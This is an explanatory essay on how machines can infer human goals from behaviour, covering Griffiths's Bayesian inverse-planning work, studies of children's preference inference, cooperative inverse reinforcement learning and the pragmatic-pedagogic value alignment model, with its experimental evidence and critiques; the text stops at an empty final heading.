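# Tom Griffiths on inferring human goals and the pragmatic-pedagogic model of value alignment

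## How can a machine infer what a person wants from what the person does?

Value alignment is the problem of making a machine's objective match the objective of the people it serves. This is easy for a chess program, because the programmer can write down what counts as winning. It is not easy for an assistant that plans someone's meals, because what people want differs from person to person and from day to day, and few people could list everything they want. Some researchers therefore build machines that start uncertain about the objective and learn it from what people do.

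Tom Griffiths, a cognitive scientist formerly at Berkeley and at Princeton since 2018, supplies much of the psychology for this work. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2015–2016 grant for "Value alignment and moral metareasoning" from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. It also lists his part in the $5.5 million grant that funded the Center for Human-Compatible AI from 2016 to 2021 under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In 2017 he and nine co-authors published "Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment", which models a person who acts partly to teach a robot her goal. The model builds on a simpler case, in which the person just does her task and an observer infers her goal.

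### Running a model of choice backwards

People infer the beliefs and desires behind each other's actions all day, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models of human decisions*, distinguish two kinds of model that a machine would need to do the same. A forward model predicts actions from goals and beliefs, and an inverse model infers goals and beliefs from actions. The inverse model depends on the forward one, as Griffiths (2017) explains in statistical terms in *Aerodynamics For Cognition*. To infer what a person wanted from what she did, an observer must first be able to predict what she would have done for each goal she might have had.

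The calculation begins with a list of possible objectives. Each is a reward function, a rule that gives every outcome a score, and its usual symbol is θ. The machine gives each θ a prior probability, which is how likely that objective seemed before the person did anything. The forward model then supplies, for each θ, the probability that a person with that objective would have acted as this person did. Bayes' rule combines the two:

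P(θ | action) = P(action | θ) × P(θ) / P(action)

The left-hand side is the machine's new belief. The denominator is the probability of the action averaged over every objective on the list. If nearly anyone would have acted that way, whatever they wanted, the action hardly changes the belief.

The simplest forward model has the person always pick the best option, which makes the inference brittle. A single absent-minded choice would have probability zero under her true objective, and Bayes' rule would strike that objective off the list for good. Most of this work assumes noisily rational choice instead, also called Boltzmann choice, in which people pick better options more often but not always:

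P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) / the sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

The rationality coefficient β sets how closely choices follow value. At β = 0 they are random, and as β grows they become optimal.

Suppose a person takes tea when she could have had coffee. Her preferred drink is worth 1 to her and the other 0, and the machine starts with even odds on which she prefers. With β = 1, a tea-lover takes tea with probability e/(e + 1), about 0.73, and a coffee-lover takes it with probability 0.27. Because the prior is even, the machine's belief that she prefers tea also becomes 0.73. If the machine instead assumes that she chooses more carefully, with β = 5, the same choice raises its belief to 0.99.

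Each cup of tea the person chooses multiplies the odds that they prefer tea by e^β, so five cups at β = 1 provide as much evidence as one cup at β = 5. The result also depends on the prior. If the machine initially believed that one person in five prefers tea, one cup at β = 1 would raise the probability of a tea preference to only 0.40, so the machine would still consider a preference for coffee more likely. If the kitchen had no coffee, both kinds of person would certainly take tea, so the choice would not change the machine's belief.

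β and value enter the formula only as a product, so more data cannot separate them. Someone who chooses tea over the other drink 73% of the time may have a preference of size 1 and a β of 1, or a preference a fifth as strong and a β of 5. To learn how strong her preference is, the machine has to get β from another source or assume it.

Most of these methods predate Griffiths's use of them. The choice rule goes back to the psychologists Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard in the 1950s, and the economist Daniel McFadden brought it into econometrics in the 1970s. Computer scientists call the task of recovering a reward function from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and produces behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out algorithms for it in 2000. In 2009 Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum combined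 noisily rational planning with Bayes' rule in "Action understanding as inverse planning" to explain how people infer one another's goals. Ho and Griffiths point out that engineers and psychologists use these tools differently. Engineers tend to fit large sets of expert demonstrations. Psychologists, including Griffiths in his own studies, want to explain how a person reaches an answer from a few observations and a lot of background knowledge.

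### What children conclude from a puppet's choices

In *The Child as Econometrician*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) asked whether young children's inferences follow this calculation. They borrowed a model that economists use to study purchases such as cars and refrigerators. In this model, an object's utility is the sum of its features' utilities, and the chance that someone chooses the object rises exponentially with that sum. They compared the model's predictions with the results of experiments with children.

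In one of these, by Tamar Kushnir, Fei Xu and Henry Wellman, three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs out of a box. Some children saw a box of only red discs, others saw one with half red discs and half blue flowers, and a third group saw one with only 18% discs. The experimenter then put out a disc, a flower and a yellow cylinder and asked the child which one Squirrel liked. Each child did this twice, with different toys. On average, the children picked the toy the puppet had taken 0.96 times out of 2 when the box held nothing else, 1.29 times when that toy made up half the box, and 1.67 times when it made up 18%.

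With the all-disc box, as in the kitchen without coffee, the puppet had no alternative, so its choices reveal nothing about its preference. A puppet with no preference would draw five discs in a row about once in 32 attempts from the half-and-half box and about once in 5,300 from the 18% box, so a liking for discs is a much better explanation of the draws from the 18% box. The model's predictions fit the children's choices closely but not perfectly. Children leaned towards the disc even after the all-disc box (random picking would give 0.67), though the lean was small enough to be chance. Lucas and colleagues suggest that the children may have thought Squirrel was free to take nothing. Adding that unseen option to the model brought its predictions closer to the data.

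Jane Hu and colleagues tested whether children also infer how strong a preference is. A puppet chose toy A over toy C five times out of five, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. Of 31 preschoolers, 86% concluded that the puppet liked A better than B, although it had never chosen between the two and had picked B more often in total. The model also predicts this, because even many choices show only that a preference exists, not that it is strong, unless they are consistent.

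Sometimes a learner has to decide what people in general are like before inferring what one person wants. Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik showed infants an adult who enjoyed raw broccoli and was disgusted by crackers, the reverse of most infants' own taste, and who then held out a hand for food. Broccoli made up 12.5% of the offers from 14-month-olds and 69% of those from 18-month-olds. Lucas and colleagues explain the difference as a shift from the hypothesis that everyone shares the same tastes to the hypothesis that each person has their own. Bayes' rule favours the first, simpler hypothesis when there is little evidence, because the second spreads its probability over many patterns that never occur. Their simulations matched the infants' behaviour best when the simpler hypothesis started with a probability of 0.9, a figure they chose after seeing that even odds fitted less well. A machine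 that moves from one household to another must also decide how much of what it has learned still applies.

The evidence from children covered only 11 different choices. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) had adults rank 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser wanted a particular item, X. Taking only candy X and passing up four others is strong evidence, while taking X along with three others and passing up just one is very weak evidence. The adults' rankings agreed with the Bayesian model. In a later experiment, participants did not expect choosers to be perfect maximisers, which favours a finite β over a model of flawless choice.

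All of this describes how people infer preferences, but not whether their inferences are true, since a squirrel puppet has no real preferences to check them against.

### When the goal is known and the beliefs are not

Griffiths's work on education offers such a check. A teacher watching a student usually knows the student's goal, which is to solve the problem, and wants to find out what the student misunderstands. In *Inferring learners' knowledge from observed actions*, Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths (2012) adapted the method to identify such misunderstandings. They described each task as a Markov decision process: a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for getting there. The value of an action, written Q, is its immediate reward plus the discounted reward the student can expect afterwards. In the model,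 students choose actions with probability proportional to exp(β × Q), a rule taken from Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum. Whereas IRL infers the rewards, this version takes them as given and infers what the student thinks each action does.

In the laboratory, 25 people learned to steer a spaceship with buttons whose effects they had to discover. Each person entered six flight plans, which were series of button presses meant to take the ship to a given place, and reported from a menu what they thought each button did. The model was given only the button presses. The beliefs it rated most probable matched the person's stated beliefs in 73% of the flight plans. When the presses fitted several beliefs equally well, the model tended to spread its probability across them, as a human observer should.

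The second test used a biology game that 127 students from seven schools had played. Students bought parts for a microbe, and the model inferred from their purchases how many mitochondria and chloroplasts each student thought best. Those inferred beliefs predicted scores on a later written test. Students who seemed to favour moderate numbers of both scored highest. *Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions* (2015), a longer account by the same three researchers, reports two laboratory experiments in which the model recovered people's beliefs about as accurately as human observers did. The researchers also used the model to give learners feedback in real time.

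Rafferty and Griffiths then applied inverse planning to students' step-by-step algebra solutions in *Diagnosing Algebra Understanding via Inverse Planning* (2014). Students could transform an equation however they liked, whereas many educational programs check only the final answer or force the work into fixed steps. The hypotheses are possible understandings of algebra, including wrong rules. One student may turn 1 + 3x into 4x or expand 3(2 + 5x) as 6 + 5x, while another may know the rules but make arithmetic mistakes. In *Using Inverse Planning for Personalized Feedback*, Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths later used the diagnosis to choose which feedback activity a learner should get.

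These are the better tests of accuracy, because the participants could say what they believed. They are also easier than the problem an assistant faces, since Rafferty and her colleagues already knew that the pilot wanted to reach the target. Someone who walks past a café may not want coffee, or may want it but not know that the café sells it. A machine that observes only the walk cannot tell a different goal from a mistaken belief. If it assumes that people know everything relevant, it will attribute actions caused by ignorance to preference.

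### Why Griffiths thinks alignment depends on this

Griffiths applied this to AI in "The Artificial Use of Human Beings", his essay for *Possible Minds* (2019), edited by John Brockman. He imagines an automated meal-planning assistant that notices its owner enjoys dessert most and starts planning meals of nothing else. Later, after learning that the owner wants protein and complains that the dog takes up too much free time, it looks up recipes for dog meat. Each step follows from something the owner did or said, but the assistant lacks an adequate account of how wants produce behaviour. Griffiths argues that machines cannot act in support of what people value unless they can infer it, so machines that infer well "must have good generative models for human behavior". A generative model is another name for a forward model.

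A machine doesn't always need to infer what a person wants in order to serve them. A thermostat serves its owner without inferring anything. Inference is necessary for open-ended help, where nobody can list the wants in advance. But it isn't enough for alignment, because a machine could infer a person's values perfectly and use them to sell her things.

Given enough data, a machine might learn a forward model of people without any psychological theory. Ho and Griffiths describe a test by Joshua Peterson and colleagues on human choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles. With the whole data set, an unconstrained neural network predicted the choices better than any existing psychological theory. A model that mixed the classic theories did equally well with far less data. These results suggest that psychological theory isn't essential but reduces the amount of data needed. It is therefore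 most useful when data are scarce, as they are for any one person's wishes.

In *Building machines that learn and think with people*, Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), with Griffiths among the senior authors, extend the argument to the era of large language models. They want "thought partners" that understand a user's goals, plans, limits and possibly false beliefs, and they propose building explicit models of the user instead of hoping that such understanding emerges from training on more text. In one of their examples, a cook asks a program called CLIPS to prepare the vegetables while she kneads the dough, and CLIPS infers that they are making pizza. A language model estimates how probable the cook's words would be under each possible intention, and the program uses Bayes' rule to infer her intention from those estimates. The language model plays the role that the choice rule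 played in the tea example. Another program, WatChat, applies the approach of the algebra studies to programming. When a piece of code surprises its author, WatChat infers the misconception that would have led her to expect something else.

The case studies show that such systems can be built, but do not compare them with a language model that has simply had more training. The paper's criticism of how little language models understood applies to the models of 2024. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that their own approach also carries a danger, because a good model of what someone wants and believes is equally useful for misleading, watching or manipulating that person.

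### Whether a score can hold what people value

Everything so far assumes that a person's wants fit into a reward function, which gives each outcome one score. Suppose two guests turn down the pork at dinner, one because he dislikes the taste and the other because he keeps a religious rule. A simple utility function gives pork a low score for both guests and predicts both refusals correctly. But a much better recipe might win over the first guest, while it would offend the second. The objection is that a single score doesn't show whether a refusal comes from a taste, a promise or a duty, or whether anything could outweigh it.

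Ho and Griffiths concede much of this. Standard models attach utility to states of the world, so they generally cannot express even a simple condition about order, such as going to the goal only after finishing another task. IRL has also traditionally left out most of the norms, rules, habits and values that people take into account when they interpret one another.

A defender can reply that the problem is the list of hypotheses, not the inference. Bayes' rule works on any hypothesis that predicts behaviour, so "she never eats pork" can go on the list next to "she dislikes pork". Researchers have already replaced plain utilities with temporal logic and small programs, and have built models that infer habits or the norms people apply in moral dilemmas. This reply seems right but incomplete. Richer hypotheses require more computation, as Ho and Griffiths acknowledge, and they also allow more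 explanations of the same behaviour. The two guests will keep refusing pork in the same way, so watching another ordinary dinner will not tell the cook which explanation fits which guest. The cook might find out by asking, or from a guest who deliberately makes her reason clear.

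## How does a robot learn a goal from a person who is trying to teach it?

Standard IRL assumes that the person does her task as usual while the robot watches. But someone who knows that a robot is learning from her has reason to act differently. Making coffee efficiently, for instance, is a poor way to teach the task, because the robot never sees where the spare coffee is or what to do with a pot that has sat on the hotplate too long. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use this example in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to argue that value alignment needs a model with two active players.

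### A shared reward that only the person knows

Their model, CIRL, is a game between a human and a robot, set up as a Markov decision process with two players. In each state s, the human takes action a_H and the robot takes action a_R. The reward r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) depends on the state, both actions, and which of a set of possible objectives θ is the true one. A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Both players know the initial probability of each objective, but only the human knows which one is true. Both receive the same reward, with nothing extra for teaching or learning. The human teaches because a better-informed robot gets her more of what she wants, and the robot learns because its reward is her actual reward.

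In one of their examples, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts out thinking that every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects her to think this way will conclude from two staples that θ is below 0.5. The average of the values it still considers possible is 0.25, so it will make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50 to her, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

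Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that she should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). Someone who ignored the robot would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. The behaviour that IRL assumes therefore isn't always the best way to teach a robot, even one that expects that behaviour.

The best strategy for each player depends on the other's, which makes the game hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a single imaginary planner can choose both strategies by solving a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which part of the state, here θ, is hidden. They also proved that the robot can act optimally using only the current state and its current belief about θ, without remembering everything that has happened. However, this solution requires the two players to agree on their whole strategies before the human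 learns θ, and the human to carry out hers without mistakes. The paper concedes that nobody can program a person to do this. A robot in a real kitchen needs a model of what people do without such an agreement.

### How a teacher and a learner anticipate each other

Griffiths and two colleagues had already built a model of this kind for teaching. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, asked which examples a helpful teacher should choose, and what a learner should conclude if he knows that the teacher is being helpful. With h for the concept and d for the example, their answer is a pair of equations:

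P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the probabilities must still be scaled to add up to 1. In the first equation, the teacher favours examples that leave the learner confident in the right concept. The number α sets how strongly she favours them. At α = 0 she picks at random among the true examples. Shafto and colleagues used α = 1 throughout. The second equation is Bayes' rule, with the teacher's way of choosing examples as the forward model.

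Each equation contains the other, so the learner has to consider what the teacher thinks the learner will think, and so on, apparently without end. A small case shows how this settles. Shafto and colleagues work through a game in which the concept is an unbroken stretch of a line, and an example is a pair of points, each marked "in" or "out". Suppose the line has three positions and the teacher wants to convey the first position alone. Three examples are true of it. Two of them, "first in, second out" and "second out, third out", fit no other stretch. The other, "first in, third out", also fits the stretch covering the first two positions.

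A teacher who picks at random uses the ambiguous example a third of the time. A learner who expects random picking will be certain after either clear example and undecided after the ambiguous one, so a helpful teacher cuts its use to 0.5/2.5, or 20%. A learner who expects this interprets the ambiguous example differently, and a teacher who knows that will use it about 16% of the time. Another round of reasoning lowers the figure to 13%, and it keeps falling towards zero. The changes get smaller as the strategies approach a fixed point, a pair of strategies that another round would not change.

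*Optimal Cooperative Inference* (2017) points out that in the simplest case the procedure is arithmetic on a table with a row for each example and a column for each concept. One rescales each row to add up to 1, then each column, and repeats. Shafto and colleagues use their equations to describe where the reasoning ends up. They don't claim that people carry out these rounds in their heads, and people may get there by some shortcut.

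They tested the model with 73 students in a "rectangle game". Eighteen of the students saw rectangles on a board and chose points to help a learner work out where each rectangle was. The computer marked each point as inside or outside. For pairs of points, the model predicts that inside points will go in the corners and outside points just beyond the edge, because these rule out the most alternatives. The students did this. After adjustment for area, the corners received 87% of the inside points. The zone nearest the rectangle received 97% of the outside points.

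All 73 students then played the learner. When they believed that a teacher had chosen two points inside the rectangle, they tended to draw a rectangle with those points in its corners, but students who had picked the points themselves without knowing where the rectangle was did not. The model's predictions fit less well when one point was inside and the other outside, because only students who had first played the teacher put the inside point in a corner. No student had a real partner, so the experiment tested the two halves of the model separately and did not test whether a teacher and learner would understand each other.

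### A person who wants dinner, not a well-informed robot

In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) put this kind of teacher into the CIRL game but changed her goal from having the learner believe the right thing, as in the 2014 work, to having the task succeed. She informs the robot only as far as that helps the task. If the robot's remaining work is the same whether she wants soup or salad, she has no reason to use a turn telling it which.

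In each turn the robot moves first, and the human sees its move before choosing her own. The model assumes this because people can usually tell what a robot is about to do once it starts moving. The model's central quantity is Q(s, b_R, a_H, a_R; θ), the total reward the team can expect if the world is in state s, the robot's belief is b_R, the players take actions a_H and a_R, and the true objective is θ. Unlike the Q in the studies of students' misunderstandings, which depended only on the state and the action, this one also depends on what the robot believes.

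The human chooses by the noisily rational rule of the tea example, with Q in place of the value of a drink:

P(a_H | s, b_R, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, b_R, a_H, a_R; θ))

This makes her a pedagogic human. Q accounts for the robot's later actions, so an action that corrects the robot's wrong belief can have a high Q even if it does nothing for the meal.

After seeing her action, the robot updates its belief:

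b_R′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, b_R, a_R; θ) × b_R(θ)

The robot uses Bayes' rule again, but its forward model is now of a person who takes the robot's belief into account. A robot that updates this way is pragmatic. A literal robot uses the same rule with a forward model of someone who is only doing the task.

The robot's own action is the one with the highest expected Q:

best a_R = the action that maximises the sum, over all θ and a_H, of b_R(θ) × P(a_H | s, b_R, a_R; θ) × Q(s, b_R, a_H, a_R; θ)

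The model assumes that the robot makes no random errors. The robot picks the action with the highest expected value, averaging over the objectives the human might have and what the human might do under each one, weighted by probability. Because Q includes future rewards, this average counts the benefit of learning more, so the best action may be to delay a step that the robot couldn't undo.

The Bellman equation, the standard tool for planning over time, joins these pieces:

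Q(s, b_R, a_H, a_R; θ) = r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ × the expected value of Q(s′, b_R′, a_H′, a_R′; θ)

The primes mark the next turn. The next state s′ depends on chance and on both actions, b_R′ is the robot's updated belief, a_R′ is the robot's best action given that belief, and a_H′ is the human's noisy choice in reply.

The robot's belief update is circular. To update its belief, the robot has to know how likely a person with each objective was to act as she did, which depends on Q. But Q depends on what the robot will do next, which depends on its updated belief. An ordinary POMDP avoids this circularity because the probability of each observation is given in advance, whereas in this game those probabilities have to be found as part of the solution.

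Fisac and colleagues solve the game backwards. On the last turn, Q is just the immediate reward, and the human's choice probabilities follow directly from it. One turn earlier, the value of every possible next state and belief is already known, so they only need to find choice probabilities and an interpretation that fit each other. The probabilities must follow from the choice rule, given how the robot will interpret each action, and the robot's interpretation must follow from those probabilities by Bayes' rule. This is a fixed point like the one in the teaching model, and it ends the regress in the same way, because another round of "she thinks that it thinks" would change nothing.

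### Why waiting can mean soup

Fisac and colleagues illustrate the model with ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach. Salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. The human and the robot can both chop and slice, but only the robot can purée or toast, so the human can't make either meal alone. She wants soup, but the robot thinks she wants salad, and she cannot or will not tell it which meal she wants. On her second turn, she waits instead of adding spinach.

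The following numbers are invented to show how the update works. Suppose the robot gives soup a probability of 0.2 and salad 0.8, and suppose that someone who wants soup always waits at this point. A literal robot imagines a person who acts as if the robot already knew the recipe. If she wanted salad, she could add the spinach herself or leave it to the robot, so the literal robot expects her to wait half the time. Its new belief in soup is

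0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33

and it carries on with the salad. A pragmatic robot imagines a person who knows that it is unsure. If she wanted salad she would add the spinach now, because waiting might lead the robot to purée the tomatoes. Suppose it expects someone who wants salad to wait only 5% of the time. Its belief in soup becomes

0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.83

and it makes soup. With β = 5, the choice rule produces the 5% if waiting lowers the expected reward of someone who wants salad by about 0.59, where the right meal is worth 1 and anything else 0. The figures support each other. Waiting is costly for her because the robot would take it as a sign of soup, and the robot can take it as a sign of soup because people who want salad avoid it.

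In the scenario that Fisac and colleagues solved, the human acts the same way with either robot, but the robots interpret her actions differently, and only the pragmatic one helps her finish the soup. In other games the human changes her behaviour too. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a kitchen where the choice is between tomato soup and a sandwich. Someone who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and someone who wants a sandwich does nothing, although she could have used the turn to prepare an ingredient. The robot can therefore infer from her waiting that she doesn't want soup. The meaning of an action depends on what else the person could have done and how the robot would have interpreted that.

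The literal robot's 0.33 is an example of a more general limit. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) proved that a literal robot can face an "inference ceiling". Suppose the true goal has one best action, and the rival goal has two equally good best actions, including that one. If the robot's initial belief in the true goal is b, seeing the action can raise it to at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational the robot assumes the person to be. For b = 0.2, this ceiling is exactly one third. Whenever b is below one third, the ceiling is below one half, so the robot still favours the wrong goal.

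In their example, a person and a robot build a shape from four blocks, and the person has one block left to place before the robot places the last. If the robot starts with more than two thirds of its belief on the wrong shape, nothing she can do will stop a literal robot from completing it. A pragmatic robot completes the right shape from any starting belief, if the person is rational enough. The two-thirds limit applies to a single action, though, and longer tasks give a literal robot more chances to learn the goal. In the soup example, each wait doubles the robot's odds on soup, so its belief in soup would reach 0.67 after three waits if it hadn't already added the spinach.

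### Four recipes and a simulated cook

To measure the benefit, Fisac and colleagues solved ChefWorld games with four recipes, which the robot at first considered equally likely. They compared the pragmatic-pedagogic solution with standard IRL, in which the human ignores what the robot is learning and the robot interprets her literally. These are the probabilities that the team cooks the right recipe:

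| The human's choices | Standard IRL | Pragmatic-pedagogic CIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy, β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| Noisy, β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| Noisy, β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1 the human's actions are so erratic that neither method does much better than picking one of the four recipes at random. The gap between the methods is widest at β = 5, where the pragmatic-pedagogic team succeeds more than twice as often as the IRL team. Even at β = 2.5, the pragmatic-pedagogic team does about as well as the IRL team with a perfectly rational human.

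The human in every cell of the table is a simulation that behaves exactly as the robot's model assumes. The results therefore show how much a team gains if the person teaches in this way and the robot knows it, but not whether real people teach this way. The comparison also changes both players at once, so it cannot show how much of the gain comes from the human's teaching and how much from the robot's interpretation.

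### Conventions, computation and what the human knows

Even with an ideal human, the equations can have more than one solution. Fisac and colleagues describe a person who presses a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Matching the colours works, but so does the reverse. If the robot brings the red object whenever she presses blue, she will press blue when she wants red, and the robot will be right to interpret it that way. Neither can do better by changing alone. But if the person follows one convention and the robot follows the other, the robot will bring the wrong object every time.

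People often solve such problems by settling on whatever seems most obvious, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. A robot needs a way to find the same focal point as the person. Shafto and colleagues get a single solution by starting their rounds of reasoning from a teacher who picks at random. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac start from a person who works as if she were alone, so each signal is based on what she would have done anyway. This seems sensible for cooking or building, where some actions suit one goal better than another. It doesn't help with the buttons, which do nothing unless the robot responds.

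A solution may also fail to give every goal its own signal. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) raises this problem for methods in which the teacher takes the best action for each goal, and it counts the 2017 model among them. If two goals share the same best action, even a perfectly pragmatic robot cannot tell them apart. The human in the 2017 model chooses noisily, so the 2019 paper's description fits her best when β is very large.

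Computation is another limit. Fisac, in a plain-language summary of *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, called the approach tractable, but the paper's claim is more cautious. Solving POMDPs exactly is PSPACE-complete, so no known method stays fast as the problems grow, and the modified version is not tractable in general either. The original CIRL solution also uses an imaginary planner that must consider every way of assigning a human action to each objective. With four possible actions and four recipes there are 256 such assignments, and with ten recipes there are more than a million. Malik and colleagues removed this exponential growth, and Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant that approximately solves a building game with more than 10^400 possible goals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac found a class of games that a robot can solve exactly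 and quickly, but it includes only games in which the person can signal any goal in one step without hindering the task.

The model assumes that the human knows what the robot believes, and of its assumptions this one bears most directly on real users. Her choice rule depends on the robot's belief, b_R, which she cannot see. Fisac and colleagues assume that she can work it out from the robot's behaviour, and they treat her errors as part of the noise that β describes. This is reasonable if her errors are small and scattered, but less so if she consistently overestimates what the robot knows. A cook who thinks the robot already knows about the soup has no reason to teach it anything, and she may spend her turn slicing bread, which both recipes need.

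## Do people teach this way, and what if the robot wrongly assumes that they do?

In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) ran two online experiments, with 60 people in each, to test whether real people teach through their actions, as the simulated cook does.

In the first, players who all knew which of three goals held the reward crossed a grid to reach it. Half earned a bonus for reaching it, and half earned one if a partner, who would see only their moves, then did well. Some routes leave an onlooker guessing between two goals for most of the way, while others rule one out early. For two of the goals, players showing the way to a partner took the clearer route in 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for the other players.

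The second experiment was closer to teaching someone's values. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), so there were eight possible reward functions. White tiles were always safe, and reaching the goal was worth 10 points. Every player knew which colours were safe. The "doing" group earned money for their own points. The "showing" group also earned money for the points another person would score on a different grid after watching them.

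The doing group took short routes. The showing group visited more of the safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth between safe colours. They returned to a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the doing group. Even a standard IRL algorithm, which interprets demonstrations literally, came closer to the true rewards when it learned from the showing group.

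The two groups won about the same number of points, because stepping on a safe tile carries no penalty. In a kitchen, a signal can use up a turn or an ingredient. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people teach when they lose nothing by it, but weak evidence about what they would give up to teach. The learner was also a person rather than a robot. Malik and colleagues found signs that people teach robots too, but they call their pilot study very preliminary.

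Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, showed the recorded routes to new participants, who judged which colours were safe. The odds of a correct judgement were 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had been trying to teach. Telling observers that they were being taught, whether or not this was true, multiplied the odds by only 1.14. The teacher's behaviour mattered more than the observer's interpretation, two effects that the cooking comparison could not separate. The 1.14 figure may be too low, since observers who were not told about teaching may have suspected it anyway.

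### Which mistake costs more

If a literal robot already gains from good teaching, there needs to be a further reason to build a pragmatic one, which assumes that the person is teaching. Milli and Dragan argue in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) that this assumption is risky, although Dragan also co-wrote the 2017 paper on the pragmatic-pedagogic model.

In their example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement and has to work out whether they may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes either path equally often, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts from even odds and sees someone on the pavement. A literal robot raises its belief that grass is forbidden to two thirds, and a pragmatic robot becomes certain. The literal robot has learned too little if the person was teaching, but if she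 was just walking, she didn't mean to tell the robot anything about the grass, and the pragmatic robot shouldn't be certain.

Milli and Dragan proved that the second mismatch is never the better one. Write U(person, robot) for the payoff that the two share:

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

The first step holds because the pragmatic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person. The second holds because the pedagogic person adapts to a literal robot, and the proof requires only that adapting doesn't make the result worse. The third holds because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person. The mismatched pairs therefore rank second (pedagogic person with literal robot) and last (literal person with pragmatic robot).

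Which robot to build depends on the size of the payoffs and how many people teach, as well as on this ranking. Suppose the pragmatic robot earns 1.00 with a person who teaches and 0.50 with one who doesn't, while the literal robot earns 0.60 and 0.55. Choosing the pragmatic robot then gains 0.40 with a person who teaches and loses 0.05 with one who doesn't, so it is the better choice if more than one person in nine teaches. With some other payoffs, the literal robot would be the better choice. The proof also assumes that the person is teaching a literal robot, whereas the person in the 2017 model expects a pragmatic one. Her signals might confuse a literal robot, in which case the second step of the proof fails.

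The test on human data is therefore more damaging. Milli and Dragan gave both robots the routes from the coloured-tile experiment and had each try to identify the true reward function from the eight options. As the proof predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one when people were trying to teach, though that difference could be due to chance.

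One reason is that people vary. The literal model better described 89.7% of the doing group, but the teaching model better described only 70.0% of the showing group. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the teaching model only 70% of the time, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still the more accurate of the two. Real teachers must also depart from the model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan could not identify.

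### A robot that doesn't know whom it is watching

A defender of the pragmatic robot could reply that it can be uncertain about whether the person is teaching, as well as about the goal. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) describe an observer who considers both where someone thinks the cookies are and whether she is trying to show him. In the grass example, a robot that gives even odds to "she is teaching" and "she is just walking" would raise its belief that grass is forbidden to 0.8. It would learn more than the literal robot and could still be corrected.

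Milli and Dragan tried a version of this. Their robot expected each action to come from the teaching model with some probability and from the literal model otherwise. The mixture described people far better than either model alone, yet the robot's guesses did not improve. They prove that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring goals, using an example in which one goal is twice as common in the data as the other but the robot treats the two as equally likely. The model that matches behaviour exactly leaves the robot undecided after an ambiguous action, while a less accurate model happens to favour the more common goal, which makes up for the wrong prior. But in the tile experiment every player demonstrated all eight reward functions, so the robot's even prior was right and the example does not explain why its guesses failed to improve.

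The defender can add that Ho and colleagues chose the teaching model's settings in the 2018 study to make simulated routes look like human ones, not to help a robot infer well. Human observers in that study also seem to have coped with the mismatch. Being told that a demonstrator was teaching helped them slightly, and the benefit did not detectably depend on whether it was true. The weakness may therefore lie in this particular model of teaching. Until someone has a better one, a robot that works with strangers would do well to interpret a person's actions almost literally at first and read more into them once she has shown that she teaches.

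### From six recipes to a house

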